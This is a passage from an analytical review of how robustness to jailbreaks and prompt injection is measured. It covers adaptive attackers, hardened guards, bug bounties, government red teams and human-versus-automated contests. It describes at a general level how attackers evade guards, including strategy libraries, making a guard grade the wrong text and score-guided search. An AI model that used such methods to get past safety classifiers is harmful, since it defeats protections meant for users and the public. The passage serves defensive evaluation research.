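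More rounds would raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing. If each round had an independent 0.3% chance of success, about 4.7% of battles would succeed within 15 rounds, less than half the observed rate. But the 0.3% is based on only three successes, so this calculation is weak evidence that the attacker learned. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison on three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers with the same 15 attempts but without that history won none.

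In a separate experiment, the attacker won 57% of battles against a defender that started afresh each round and 31% against one that kept the conversation history. When the attacker's instructions were also written for a continuous conversation, it won 15%. An input guard that scores each message on its own has the same weakness as the defender without the history, because nothing in the latest message shows that it is the fifteenth attempt.

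Attacks found by an adaptive attacker succeed much less often when they are reused as a fixed test set. Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful battles. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the original defender and 12% of the time against the other two defenders. Transfer was also uneven. Attacks found against GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks found against Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A developer who tests a new guard on attacks that defeated an older one is therefore running a static test, even if an adaptive attacker originally found those attacks.

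### Hardened guards when the attacker adapts again

Developers often respond to a successful attack by training the guard on examples of it. The retrained guard usually does well on similar examples, but an attacker can run the loop again against it. Two studies from 2026 tested how much of the improvement remains when attackers do this.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, built an attacker and a guard that develop together. The attacker keeps a library of strategies for disguising a request and chooses the next one based on failed attempts. With 200 strategies and at most 60 queries per request, it evaded the guard Qwen3Guard on 99.7% of HarmBench requests, using an average of 2.7 queries, and another guard, YuFeng-XGuard, on 99.2%, using an average of 3.7. An attempt counted if the guard labelled it safe and a judge model found that it still asked for the same harmful thing. No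 chat model had to answer, so these are evasion rates, unlike the success rates on AgentDojo. The query averages are also calculated differently from the AgentDojo medians, because they include each failure as 60 queries.

Qi and colleagues then trained a new guard, starting from Qwen3Guard. In each of 20 rounds, the attacker disguised both harmful and harmless requests to fool the current version, and the guard was trained on the results. Including harmless requests was meant to keep the guard from treating any disguise as a sign of harm. The final guard flagged an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts on nine public test sets, up from 84.7% for Qwen3Guard, and allowed nearly all prompts in six sets of ordinary questions.

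The guard did less well against kinds of attack that were not in its training. Qi and colleagues kept several families of attack out of the training and used them to make a fixed set of test prompts. The version of the guard from when the library held 50 strategies missed 54% of these prompts, and the version from the 200-strategy stage missed 26%. Training against a changing attacker therefore roughly halved the evasion rate on unfamiliar attacks, but 26% is still far above the 5% average on the public test sets. The attacker received no feedback from the guard on these prompts, so an attacker that could adapt to the final guard would probably evade it more than 26% of the time.

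The researchers also saved copies of the attacker and the guard at each stage and tested them against each other. Later guards resisted earlier attackers better, so they had not forgotten old attacks. But an attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guard from the 50-strategy stage. Other groups had already trained chat models, rather than separate guards, against attackers that developed alongside them. The DARWIN attacker succeeded against four of those models on 92% to 100% of requests.

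*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) gives the hardened guard's attacker much more freedom. Many guards receive the text they are checking inside a longer prompt, and an attacker can add material that leads the guard to grade a harmless passage instead of the harmful request. Kanwat trained a guard called Shieldstral to score the whole text at least as high as its most harmful part, then tested it on kinds of attack that were not in the training data. Kanwat also tested it against an attacker that knew the defence, could see the guard's score and could call the guard up to 300 times per request while searching for new attacks. This attacker was a simple program that altered parts of its best attempt, but it followed the same loop as a language-model attacker.

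| Attack | How successes are counted | Original guard | Hardened guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks of kinds absent from training | Per attempt | 75% | 0.8% to 1.6% |
| Systematic trial of 654 attack forms and 30 variations | At least one success per request | 50 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Search guided by the guard's score | At least one success per request | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |

The hardened guard is almost immune to the systematic trial but almost useless against the guided search. Part of this contrast could come from counting successes per attempt or per request. An attack with a 1.2% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 300 attempts about 97% of the time, if the attempts were independent. They were not independent in the systematic trial, which made more than twice as many attempts per request as the guided search but got only four requests past the guard. A few vulnerable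 requests must therefore account for most of the hardened guard's misses. The guided search got past the guard on requests where hundreds of unguided attempts had failed. Besides feedback, it had the advantage of a larger stock of harmless text, which all its successful attempts used.

In 34 of its 47 successes, the search used an arrangement that appeared in under 2% of the training attacks. This suggests that the guard had learned to resist the arrangements it saw often but remained vulnerable to others. Kanwat also repeated the search without text that imitated the guard's prompt, allowing it to add only harmless passages, and it still got 26 of the 50 requests past the guard. Training against this family of attacks therefore left a more general weakness, which tests limited to that family would not have revealed. GCG succeeded on all 20 of the requests it was run on.

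All these rates exclude harmful requests that the guard missed without an attack. The original Shieldstral flagged 47% of harmful prompts in Kanwat's clean test sample, and the hardened version flagged about the same share. A 1% evasion rate here means that the attack got 1% of the harmful prompts the guard had originally flagged past it, not that the guard blocks 99% of harmful requests.

### Why these rates age

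Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, achieved a 71% success rate against PIGuard when it could see the detector's scores. A different attacker model could achieve a different rate next year, even if PIGuard is unchanged.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the attacker's strength, even among models of the same period. In the ICML benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 won 16.8% of its battles as attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%. With Opus as the defender, the success rate was 14.3% when another copy of Opus attacked and 2.9% when GPT-5.4 did. The three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single attacker, but took three times as many battles.

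In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) looked for a general pattern across more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They ran four kinds of attack, with up to 25 attempts per request, and measured each model's general ability with a standard knowledge and reasoning test. The attackers' average success rate rose almost linearly with their ability. Against a given target, success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Many of the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the individual rates are out of date, but the 2025 reasoning models among the targets also followed the trend closely.

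The targets were chat models, so applying this pattern to guards is an extrapolation. If it does apply, guards are at a disadvantage, because they are usually kept small to be fast and cheap to run, and a released guard does not improve while new attacker models become more capable. However, four early Llama models resisted attack much better than their general ability predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that heavy safety training can keep a model robust for longer, and a guard's specialised training might have a similar effect.

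Attackers can also improve without a more capable language model. The DARWIN attacker writes its prompts with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small and old model, and gets its strength from its library of strategies and its way of choosing among them. With a limit of 60 queries, DARWIN evaded Qwen3Guard on 99.7% of HarmBench requests, while six other attacks with the same limit evaded it on 59% to 84%. The 60 queries do not include the many trials on another model that it took to build the library. Jain and colleagues also found that success rates differed by 23 percentage points between teams' attack programs in an open competition where every team had to use the same small model.

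Success rates also depend on how often the attacker model refuses to write jailbreaks. Companies train their models to refuse harmful work, which can include writing jailbreaks. Panfilov and colleagues removed this obstacle by retraining 22 attacker models on about 1,500 harmful examples, and Nasr and colleagues used a model without safety training for reinforcement learning. Jain and colleagues used ordinary commercial models and list the attackers' refusals as a limit on what their benchmark can find. A researcher who repeats such an experiment with a newer attacker that refuses more often could record a lower success rate and wrongly conclude that the defence had improved. Tests with attackers that refuse also underestimate the threat from criminals, who can remove the refusals from an open model just as researchers do.

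The defender partly controls what feedback the attacker gets. Kanwat, like Nasr and colleagues, let the attacker see the guard's score, which is realistic for a guard that anyone can download. A company that runs its own guard can return only a refusal, which need not reveal whether the guard or the chat model was responsible. The DARWIN attacker rewarded its strategies based only on success or failure and still needed fewer than four queries on average, so hiding the score does not make a guard safe. But an evasion rate measured with visible scores may overstate what an attacker could achieve against the same guard with hidden scores.

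## Bug bounties and other human red-teaming of classifiers

A company that keeps its classifier's weights and scores secret can still run a bug bounty, in which people attack the real system protected by the classifier and report what works. Participants may spend thousands of hours and produce a handful of serious findings or none.

### How a bounty is run

Sharma and colleagues describe one bounty in unusual detail. They ran it through HackerOne, which organises bug bounties, to test a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The classifiers protected the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results are dated, but Anthropic's later bounties largely follow the same design.

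About 800 people applied. Another Anthropic model scored their written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and the researchers invited 405 of them, most of whom had some jailbreaking experience. Only 183 became active participants, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three.

Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with a description of the system's architecture. They had to find one strategy that made the model answer all ten. A language model judged the answers against a checklist of key points that the researchers drew from the replies of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it earned at least half the points that the model without safeguards earned on average.

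A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered. For most of the programme, participants learned which answers had passed and could resubmit once. A real attacker would not get this feedback, and a person without the relevant expertise usually can't tell whether technical instructions are correct.

The researchers estimated the hours worked from usage logs. They divided time into equal intervals and counted an interval as work if the participant sent at least one query during it. They chose the interval length by matching the totals to the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. The estimate is 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 total hours. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is the lower end of that interval, cautiously rounded down. Participants may have overstated their hours in the survey,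 which would make the estimate too high.

### What the first bounty found

Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions at half the detail of the unguarded model. Nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard of about the same detail as the unguarded model, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. Partial successes also earned money, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

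One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak. It worked because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues did not count it, because the classifier had caught the harmful content. That exclusion makes sense in a test of classifiers, but an attacker could have used the same error. The finding of no universal jailbreak therefore applies to the classifiers, not to everything participants could attack.

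The judge also scored some attackers too highly. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the checklist, with long or loosely related answers that earned points for mentioning the right terms. Sharma and colleagues examined many of these answers by hand and considered them much less useful than their scores suggested.

Simon Willison, a software developer, objected to the goal itself. On his blog, Willison argued that a jailbreak which works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs correct help at nearly every step. They illustrate this with a simple model in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant. If a project has ten independent steps, the chance of detailed answers to all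 of them is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

The steps of a real project are not independent, and an attacker may already know some of them or find them elsewhere. Attackers can also share jailbreaks. At least four reports answered even the hardest of the ten questions at half detail, so a group that pooled its reports could have covered all ten at that standard. Some of those answers would have been less useful than they looked. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got answers to all ten questions, and a separate $10,000 prize for the first team to get them with several prompts.

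A bounty tests the whole guarded system, so it gives no evasion rate for the input classifier. Sharma and colleagues did take one measurement that helps to separate the parts. They ran a random tenth of the participants' queries through different versions of the system and counted how often the reply reached half the unguarded model's detail:

| System | Attack success rate, per query |
|---|---|
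| Chat model without safety training | about 16% |
| Chat model with safety training | about 14% |
| The same, with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier provided most of the protection on these queries. The success rate was low even without safeguards because participants had often changed a question so much to get it past the classifiers that the answer was no longer harmful. The test was static, so it does not measure how well people would do against the input classifier alone.

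### The people and the automated test attacked different classifiers

The summary of *Constitutional Classifiers* reports the bounty alongside an automated test and a small rise in refusals, but the bounty tested the prototype and the other two results come from later classifiers.

The researchers had built the prototype to be as robust as possible, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it too strict to deploy. They then trained new classifiers from a smaller model, reset the thresholds and limited the subject to chemical weapons. In the automated test, the system with these classifiers refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the chat model alone. The new classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

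The results from human attackers therefore apply to a guard that was too strict to use. The usable version was tested on a fixed set of 5,681 held-out attempts, built from techniques and disguises that the researchers had left out when they expanded the training data. This is a harder test than repeating the training examples, but at that point nobody had reported how the usable version would do against people.

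### The public demo

Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online from 3 to 10 February 2025 and invited anyone to attack it. The demo had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automated judge decided when a participant had passed. According to Anthropic, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the demo and had more than 300,000 chat interactions.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their strategies a universal jailbreak and another borderline, because its author had to supply parts of one answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but without a strategy that Anthropic considered universal. Anthropic paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

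If the demo had lasted five days, Anthropic could have reported that the system withstood every attack. The result also depends on what one counts. The universal jailbreak is one success in more than 300,000 interactions, or about 0.003 per thousand, while the four winners are 1.2% of the 339 participants. Anthropic's chart gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first level, so the total appears to leave out everyone who failed it.

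Anthropic points out two ways in which the demo was easier than a real attack. The judge told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. With a real product, the company could also update the classifiers and investigate people who repeatedly triggered them, but it did neither during the week of the demo. However, a real attacker is not limited to a week.

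### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues use their own measure, high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, to assess four guarded systems that received very different amounts of testing. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. An attack can therefore count without being universal.

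| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals, which the paper does not report, are calculated from the counts, assuming that each query has the same small, independent chance of producing a finding.

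The first row shows that the prototype's clean result in the first bounty did not carry over to a version that a company could deploy, a question the 2025 paper left open. The older system in this row has the same basic design as the prototype, but it refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic instead of 44%. Four of its 13 vulnerabilities let attackers get answers to all eight questions at half detail.

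The number of queries is an imperfect measure of effort. In the final system's campaign, participants sent about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, an average of one every 32 seconds. Some of them were probably using scripts. A participant who sends 10,000 variations of a hopeless idea lowers the vulnerability rate without showing that the system is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues excluded users who had 5% or fewer of their queries refused by the classifiers, because those users might not have been red-teaming. This removes some irrelevant traffic but could also remove a participant who was unusually good at avoiding refusals.

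For the last two systems, the organisers also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and their checklists for practice, raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted the money towards universal attacks. The chat model behind the guard changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues do not expect the first model change to matter much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The practice material and larger rewards should have helped the attackers, so the two-stage system may be somewhat stronger than the exchange classifier despite their equal rates, although the new questions may have been harder.

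The reported discovery times are also difficult to compare. The four attacks that got the older system to answer every question took an average of 27 self-reported hours to develop. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The five high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the final system took 30.

Like the median query counts on AgentDojo, these times exclude failed attempts. The final system's one vulnerability took its finder 30 hours, but participants together spent 1,736 hours for that finding, about 58 times as long. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the fastest discovery took longest on the final system. This is partly because that system had only one discovery, and the fastest of 13 will usually be quicker than a single one, even if the systems are equally strong.

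### What 15 findings can show

Cunningham and colleagues report 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt for the exchange classifier than for the older system. Their counts give a factor of 2.1:

(13 / 695,000) / (2 / 226,000) ≈ 2.1.

There are only 15 findings behind this comparison. Suppose that the two systems were equally robust. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%, so each finding would have a 24.5% chance of being against it. The number of findings against it would follow a binomial distribution, and the chance of two or fewer is

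P(0) + P(1) + P(2) = 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25.

A result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would therefore occur about one time in four by chance. The 95% interval for the factor runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the data are consistent with the exchange classifier being anywhere from about half as robust as the older system to about 19 times as robust.

The comparison between the older system and the final one is also inconclusive. If those two were equally robust, a split of 13 to 1 or better for the final system would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had eight findings in 993,000 queries. A split this favourable to them would occur by chance about 4% of the time. It is reasonable to think the newer designs are better as a group, but ranking them against each other would require much more testing.

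Even these intervals may understate the uncertainty, because the findings may not be independent. One participant can submit several attacks based on the same weakness, or several participants can learn the same trick from a public forum. Thirteen vulnerabilities might then amount to only four or five separate discoveries.

### What zero findings allow

The first bounty produced no universal jailbreak, but that does not mean that the rate was zero. If discoveries occur independently at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−rT). The highest rate that would still give a 5% chance of no discoveries is

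r = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

For 3,000 hours, this gives an upper limit of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. With the central estimate of 4,720 hours, the limit falls to about 0.6 per 1,000 hours. Both figures are the upper ends of 95% confidence ranges, so much lower rates also fit the result.

The February demo had one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, which is within this limit. At that rate, a bounty of 4,720 hours would find none about 28% of the time. The difference between one universal jailbreak and none is therefore not good evidence that the demo's classifiers were weaker than the prototype's.

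In practice, discoveries do not occur at a constant rate, because participants have to learn how the system reacts before they can develop a serious attack. Experts also tend to find more per hour than beginners. Active participants in the first bounty spent about 26 hours each on average, and those in the demo about 11. Against the exchange classifier, the one attack that got every question answered took 100 hours. A thousand people who each give up after three hours would also log 3,000 hours, but they might all stop long before the point where one persistent expert would succeed.

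When FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, finds no universal attack on a model, it estimates how much finding one would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports its tests of several hundred thousand automatically assembled prompts against four models with their safeguards. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its tools would probably cost more than $14,000. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58. These figures assume an attacker with little skill. For some models, an expert who could learn from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. An estimate based on an unskilled attacker's effort, whether in hours or dollars, can therefore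 be far too high for a skilled one.

### Experts outside the bounties

A bounty can miss jailbreaks, as the two-stage system shows. Participants sent it 569,000 queries, and none of their jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. They do not say how many experts took part or how long they worked, so these successes cannot be added to the table. They report no comparable expert test of the final system.

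Government institutes also employ such experts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its red team needs to find a universal jailbreak. This took minutes for one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly 40 times as long, according to the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. An expert team that keeps going until it succeeds produces a time for every system, which avoids one problem with a bounty's discovery times. But the result depends on a few people, who gain experience with each system. If the team is faster than it was a year ago, an increase from minutes to hours understates how much the safeguards have improved.

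The time a jailbreak takes also depends on the subject of the request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's red team describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests, which its developer had focused on, and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The bounties described here concentrate on these heavily defended subjects. A good result on biological weapons is therefore weak evidence of how the same system handles requests for help with fraud.

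The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the AISI team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. It also describes how the team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to another system until it complied. The second attack is human red-teaming only in a loose sense, since people chose the approach but a program sent most of the prompts.

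Government experts may have much better access than bounty participants. CyberScoop reports that for tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitors. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It found universal jailbreaks through both manual work and automated attacks, and OpenAI used them to improve its monitoring. Experts with this much access are good at finding weaknesses, but the time they need is a weaker guide to how long an outsider who sees only refusals would take.

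The jailbreak section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the chat model without the classifiers that protect it in production. In one test, automated attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The test is demanding, but its results cannot be compared with those of a bug bounty on the full system, including its classifiers.

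### What participants have to find, and what they report

A successful bounty report proves that somebody could break the system and shows roughly how much effort it took. If nobody succeeds, all we learn is that the people who took part, for the reward offered, did not find what the organisers asked for. The difficulty also depends on what the organisers ask for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one prompt that got answers to five questions in a new chat without triggering moderation, whereas the GPT-5 programme had required ten answers. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of success on each question would get all five answers 33% of the time and all ten 11% of the time, so a universal jailbreak in the newer programme would not prove that GPT-5.5 was weaker than GPT-5.

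In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made this programme permanent and private and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement does not report how many people took part in the earlier rounds, how long they worked or whether anyone won. Without those details, even a large unclaimed prize provides almost no information about robustness.

Companies also decide what counts as a serious finding and when to fix it. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Even with those contacts, he and his co-authors report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some companies dispute the severity of findings and don't guarantee that they will act on them. They found that among developers of the most advanced models, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Other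 developers' systems may therefore lack reported jailbreaks only because people who find them have nowhere to report them.

People who intend to use or sell a jailbreak have little reason to report it to the developer. Anthropic therefore supplements its bounty by using more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreaks offline and by paying outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for signs of them.

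## The same defences under automated search and human contestants

The bounties described above show what people can do against a company's classifiers, but they did not include an automated attacker working on the same targets under the same rules. Nasr and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by running their search attack on AgentDojo and also holding a contest in which people attacked the same kind of agent behind the same defences.

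### How the contest worked

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. In each challenge, a participant saw the user's task and the planted task, wrote text that the agent would encounter in its data, and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The benchmark then automatically checked whether the attack had worked, and human judges settled appeals.

A successful text earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest successful text in each challenge won $200. This gave participants a reason to keep submitting after succeeding, which affects the success rates below.

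The contestants and the search attack worked under different conditions:

| | Search attack | Contestants |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a detector | Saw its score and verdict | Did not know whether there was a defence |
| Other feedback | The agent's output, with a rating from a critic model | The agent's reasoning and tool calls, then a pass or fail |
| Goal | The planted task | The planted task and the user's task, in as few tokens as possible |
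| Effort per scenario | One run of up to 800 queries | Many people, usually fewer than 500 |

In their main results, Nasr and colleagues counted a human attack as successful if the agent carried out the planted task, whether or not it also completed the user's task. That removes only one of the differences.

### The 29 shared scenarios

The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common, each a combination of tasks, model and defence. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of scenarios within its 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues conclude that human experts still usefully complement automated attacks.

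The 100% figure combines the results of all the contestants, whereas the search had one run per scenario and no restarts. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this difference and expect that the search would do much better with several independent runs. They also describe the contestants as more efficient, because the best participant needed as few as 50 queries. However, the query limit in that comparison seems to apply to each person separately, so 400 people with 50 queries each could make up to 20,000 queries on one scenario.

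Comparing the search with individuals gives a much closer result. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75% (about 22 scenarios), about two more than the search, which succeeded on 69% (20 scenarios). The other two did worse than the search. The participants put more effort into some scenarios than others, and people who attempt every challenge in a contest are unlikely to be typical.

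### Four success rates for one detector

The results for PromptGuard in front of an agent running on GPT-5 Mini show how far apart the published figures can be:

| Attack success rate | What counts as a success | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The benchmark's fixed template works | AgentDojo samples |
| 75% | The search finds at least one working text in 800 queries | 80 AgentDojo samples |
| 1.0% to 1.3% | A contestant's submission works | All submissions for one pair of tasks |
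| 100% | Any contestant succeeds at least once | That same pair of tasks |

The range in the third row covers two reasoning settings of GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues do not list the 29 shared scenarios, but they say the scenarios include every defence they tested on AgentDojo and that GPT-5 Mini was one of the models. This combination is therefore probably among the 29. The 100% holds either way, because any success rate above zero means that somebody succeeded.

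The search looks far more effective than the contestants if one compares 75% with 1%, but the order reverses if both are counted per attempt. The search succeeded on 60 of the 80 samples and failed on 20. The failures alone used 20 × 800 = 16,000 queries, so the search had fewer than

60 / 16,000 ≈ 0.4%

first successes per query. The contestants' 1% has an advantage in this comparison, because it can include several successes by the same person, while the search figure counts only the first success on each sample.

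Against GPT-5 Mini without PromptGuard, the search again succeeded on 75% of samples, and 0.6% to 1.4% of human submissions worked. Neither result clearly shows that PromptGuard made this agent safer. The fixed template also failed every time without PromptGuard, so the 0% in the table reflects the model's own resistance to an old attack.

### Why success rates rose when a detector was present

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3% of human submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. Taken at face value, these rates would mean that the detector made the agent more than twice as easy to attack.

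The same thing happened with other models and defences. For each of five defences, Nasr and colleagues chose one pair of tasks and ran it with and without the defence on six models or reasoning settings. The table counts how often the success rate per submission was higher or lower with the defence:

| Defence | Higher with the defence | Lower with the defence | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 5 | 1 | 0 |
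| Protect AI | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Spotlighting | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| MELON | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Both change what the agent reads, so they could conceivably make some attacks easier. PromptGuard and Protect AI only look for suspicious text and block it, which should not help an attack succeed. Apart from chance, the likely explanation is that people sent different prompts to the guarded agents than to the unguarded ones. The role of chance is hard to judge because the paper gives these rates without the number of submissions.

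The paper does not explain the pattern either, so any explanation is inference. One possible cause is that participants reused prompts between the guarded and unguarded versions, which had the same tasks. For example, a participant might fail 19 times against the unguarded agent and then succeed, for a success rate of 5%. If the detector on the guarded agent then blocks the working prompt once and a small change gets it through, the success rate there is 50%, even though the detector made the attack harder. This explanation requires that many participants attacked the unguarded version first, and the paper does not give the order.

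The prize for short prompts could have a similar effect. A person who has found a working prompt may submit ten shorter versions, most of which also work. A challenge where a few people do this will have a higher success rate than one where everyone stops after their first success.

The two versions may also have attracted different people. Participants chose what to attempt, and beginners may have given up before they reached some challenges. Nasr and colleagues mention that some participants submitted prompts repeatedly, possibly with a script, which could lower the rate for whichever version they chose.

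Reuse and shortening seem the most likely causes, since the contest's design encouraged both. The results for MELON fit this explanation. MELON checks what the agent does when the user's request is missing, so many prompts that work on an unguarded agent would probably fail if an attacker reused them against it.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe the same problem in their contest, where teams sent emails to trick an AI assistant into taking an action its user had not requested. They warn that success per submission can't be used to rank defences, because a team may fail many times while developing an attack against one defence, then use only the finished version against the next. Teams that eventually beat Microsoft's Prompt Shield classifier made an average of 157 submissions before their first success on the first level and about 50 on each of the other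 three, which suggests that they were reusing what they had learned.

Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore divided the number of teams that beat a defence by the number that tried. The contest's main phase used models from 2024, so its rates are out of date, but they show how much the choice of measure matters. Of the 370,724 submissions, 0.8% succeeded. On the last level, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried beat Prompt Shield, 32% beat a language model used as a detector, and 17% beat all the defences combined. The team-based rate doesn't depend on the number of failed attempts or the order in which teams attacked, but teams still chose which defences to try.

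Organisers can also reduce these biases when they design a contest. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) uses data from a public game in which players try to extract a password from a guarded model. It describes levels that appear in random order, so that practice does not always favour the same defence. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of 13 models with random ones that differed for each participant. The first model on the list was selected by default, so each participant's starting target was effectively random. The team also removed exact duplicates before calculating success rates, but this would not remove a series of slightly shortened prompts.

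### The 2024 Scale AI study

In an earlier comparison, people outperformed automated attacks by a much larger margin. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, August 2024) compared experienced red-teamers from Scale AI with six automated attacks, including GCG. The targets were four versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each hardened against jailbreaks in a different way. None had a separate guard, and all are now out of date.

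The red-teamers tried to get harmful answers to 240 requests from HarmBench. Up to three people could try each request independently, each for up to 30 minutes. They used an ordinary chat window and could take as many turns as they liked. The automated attacks had only one turn, although two of them, including GCG, used the model's weights.

| Defence | Success rate, people | Success rate, any of the six automated attacks | Success rate, best single automated attack |
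|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |

All these rates are shares of the 240 requests. People also succeeded on 70.4% of requests against the fourth defence, CYGNET. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but that was in a separate test, which may have given the model different instructions.

Li and colleagues judged the human attacks more strictly than the automated ones. A human attack counted as a success only if at least one human reviewer and then GPT-4o accepted it, and GPT-4o rejected roughly 6% to 12% of the attacks the reviewers had approved. For automated attacks, GPT-4o picked out the likely successes and a person checked them. The judging is therefore unlikely to explain why the human attackers did better.

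The number of turns could explain much of it. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. On average, people succeeded on 71% of requests across the four defences, so they succeeded in a single turn on only about

0.08 × 71% ≈ 6%.

This is close to the best automated attack's rate against RR and LAT. It doesn't show how well people would have done if limited to one turn, because they would have written different prompts under that limit. The study therefore can't separate the advantage of being human from the advantage of having a conversation. Automated attackers also benefit greatly from further tries. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, the attackers' success rate was 0% to 1% when only the first round counted, although later rounds were fresh attempts, not further turns in one conversation.

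The human and automated budgets were also very different. Testing one defence could take up to 360 hours of human work, with three people spending 30 minutes on each of 240 requests. The automated attacks ran with their default settings, and Li and colleagues note that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more. They warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison or as evidence that human red-teaming is superior.

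### Other comparisons of people and automated attackers

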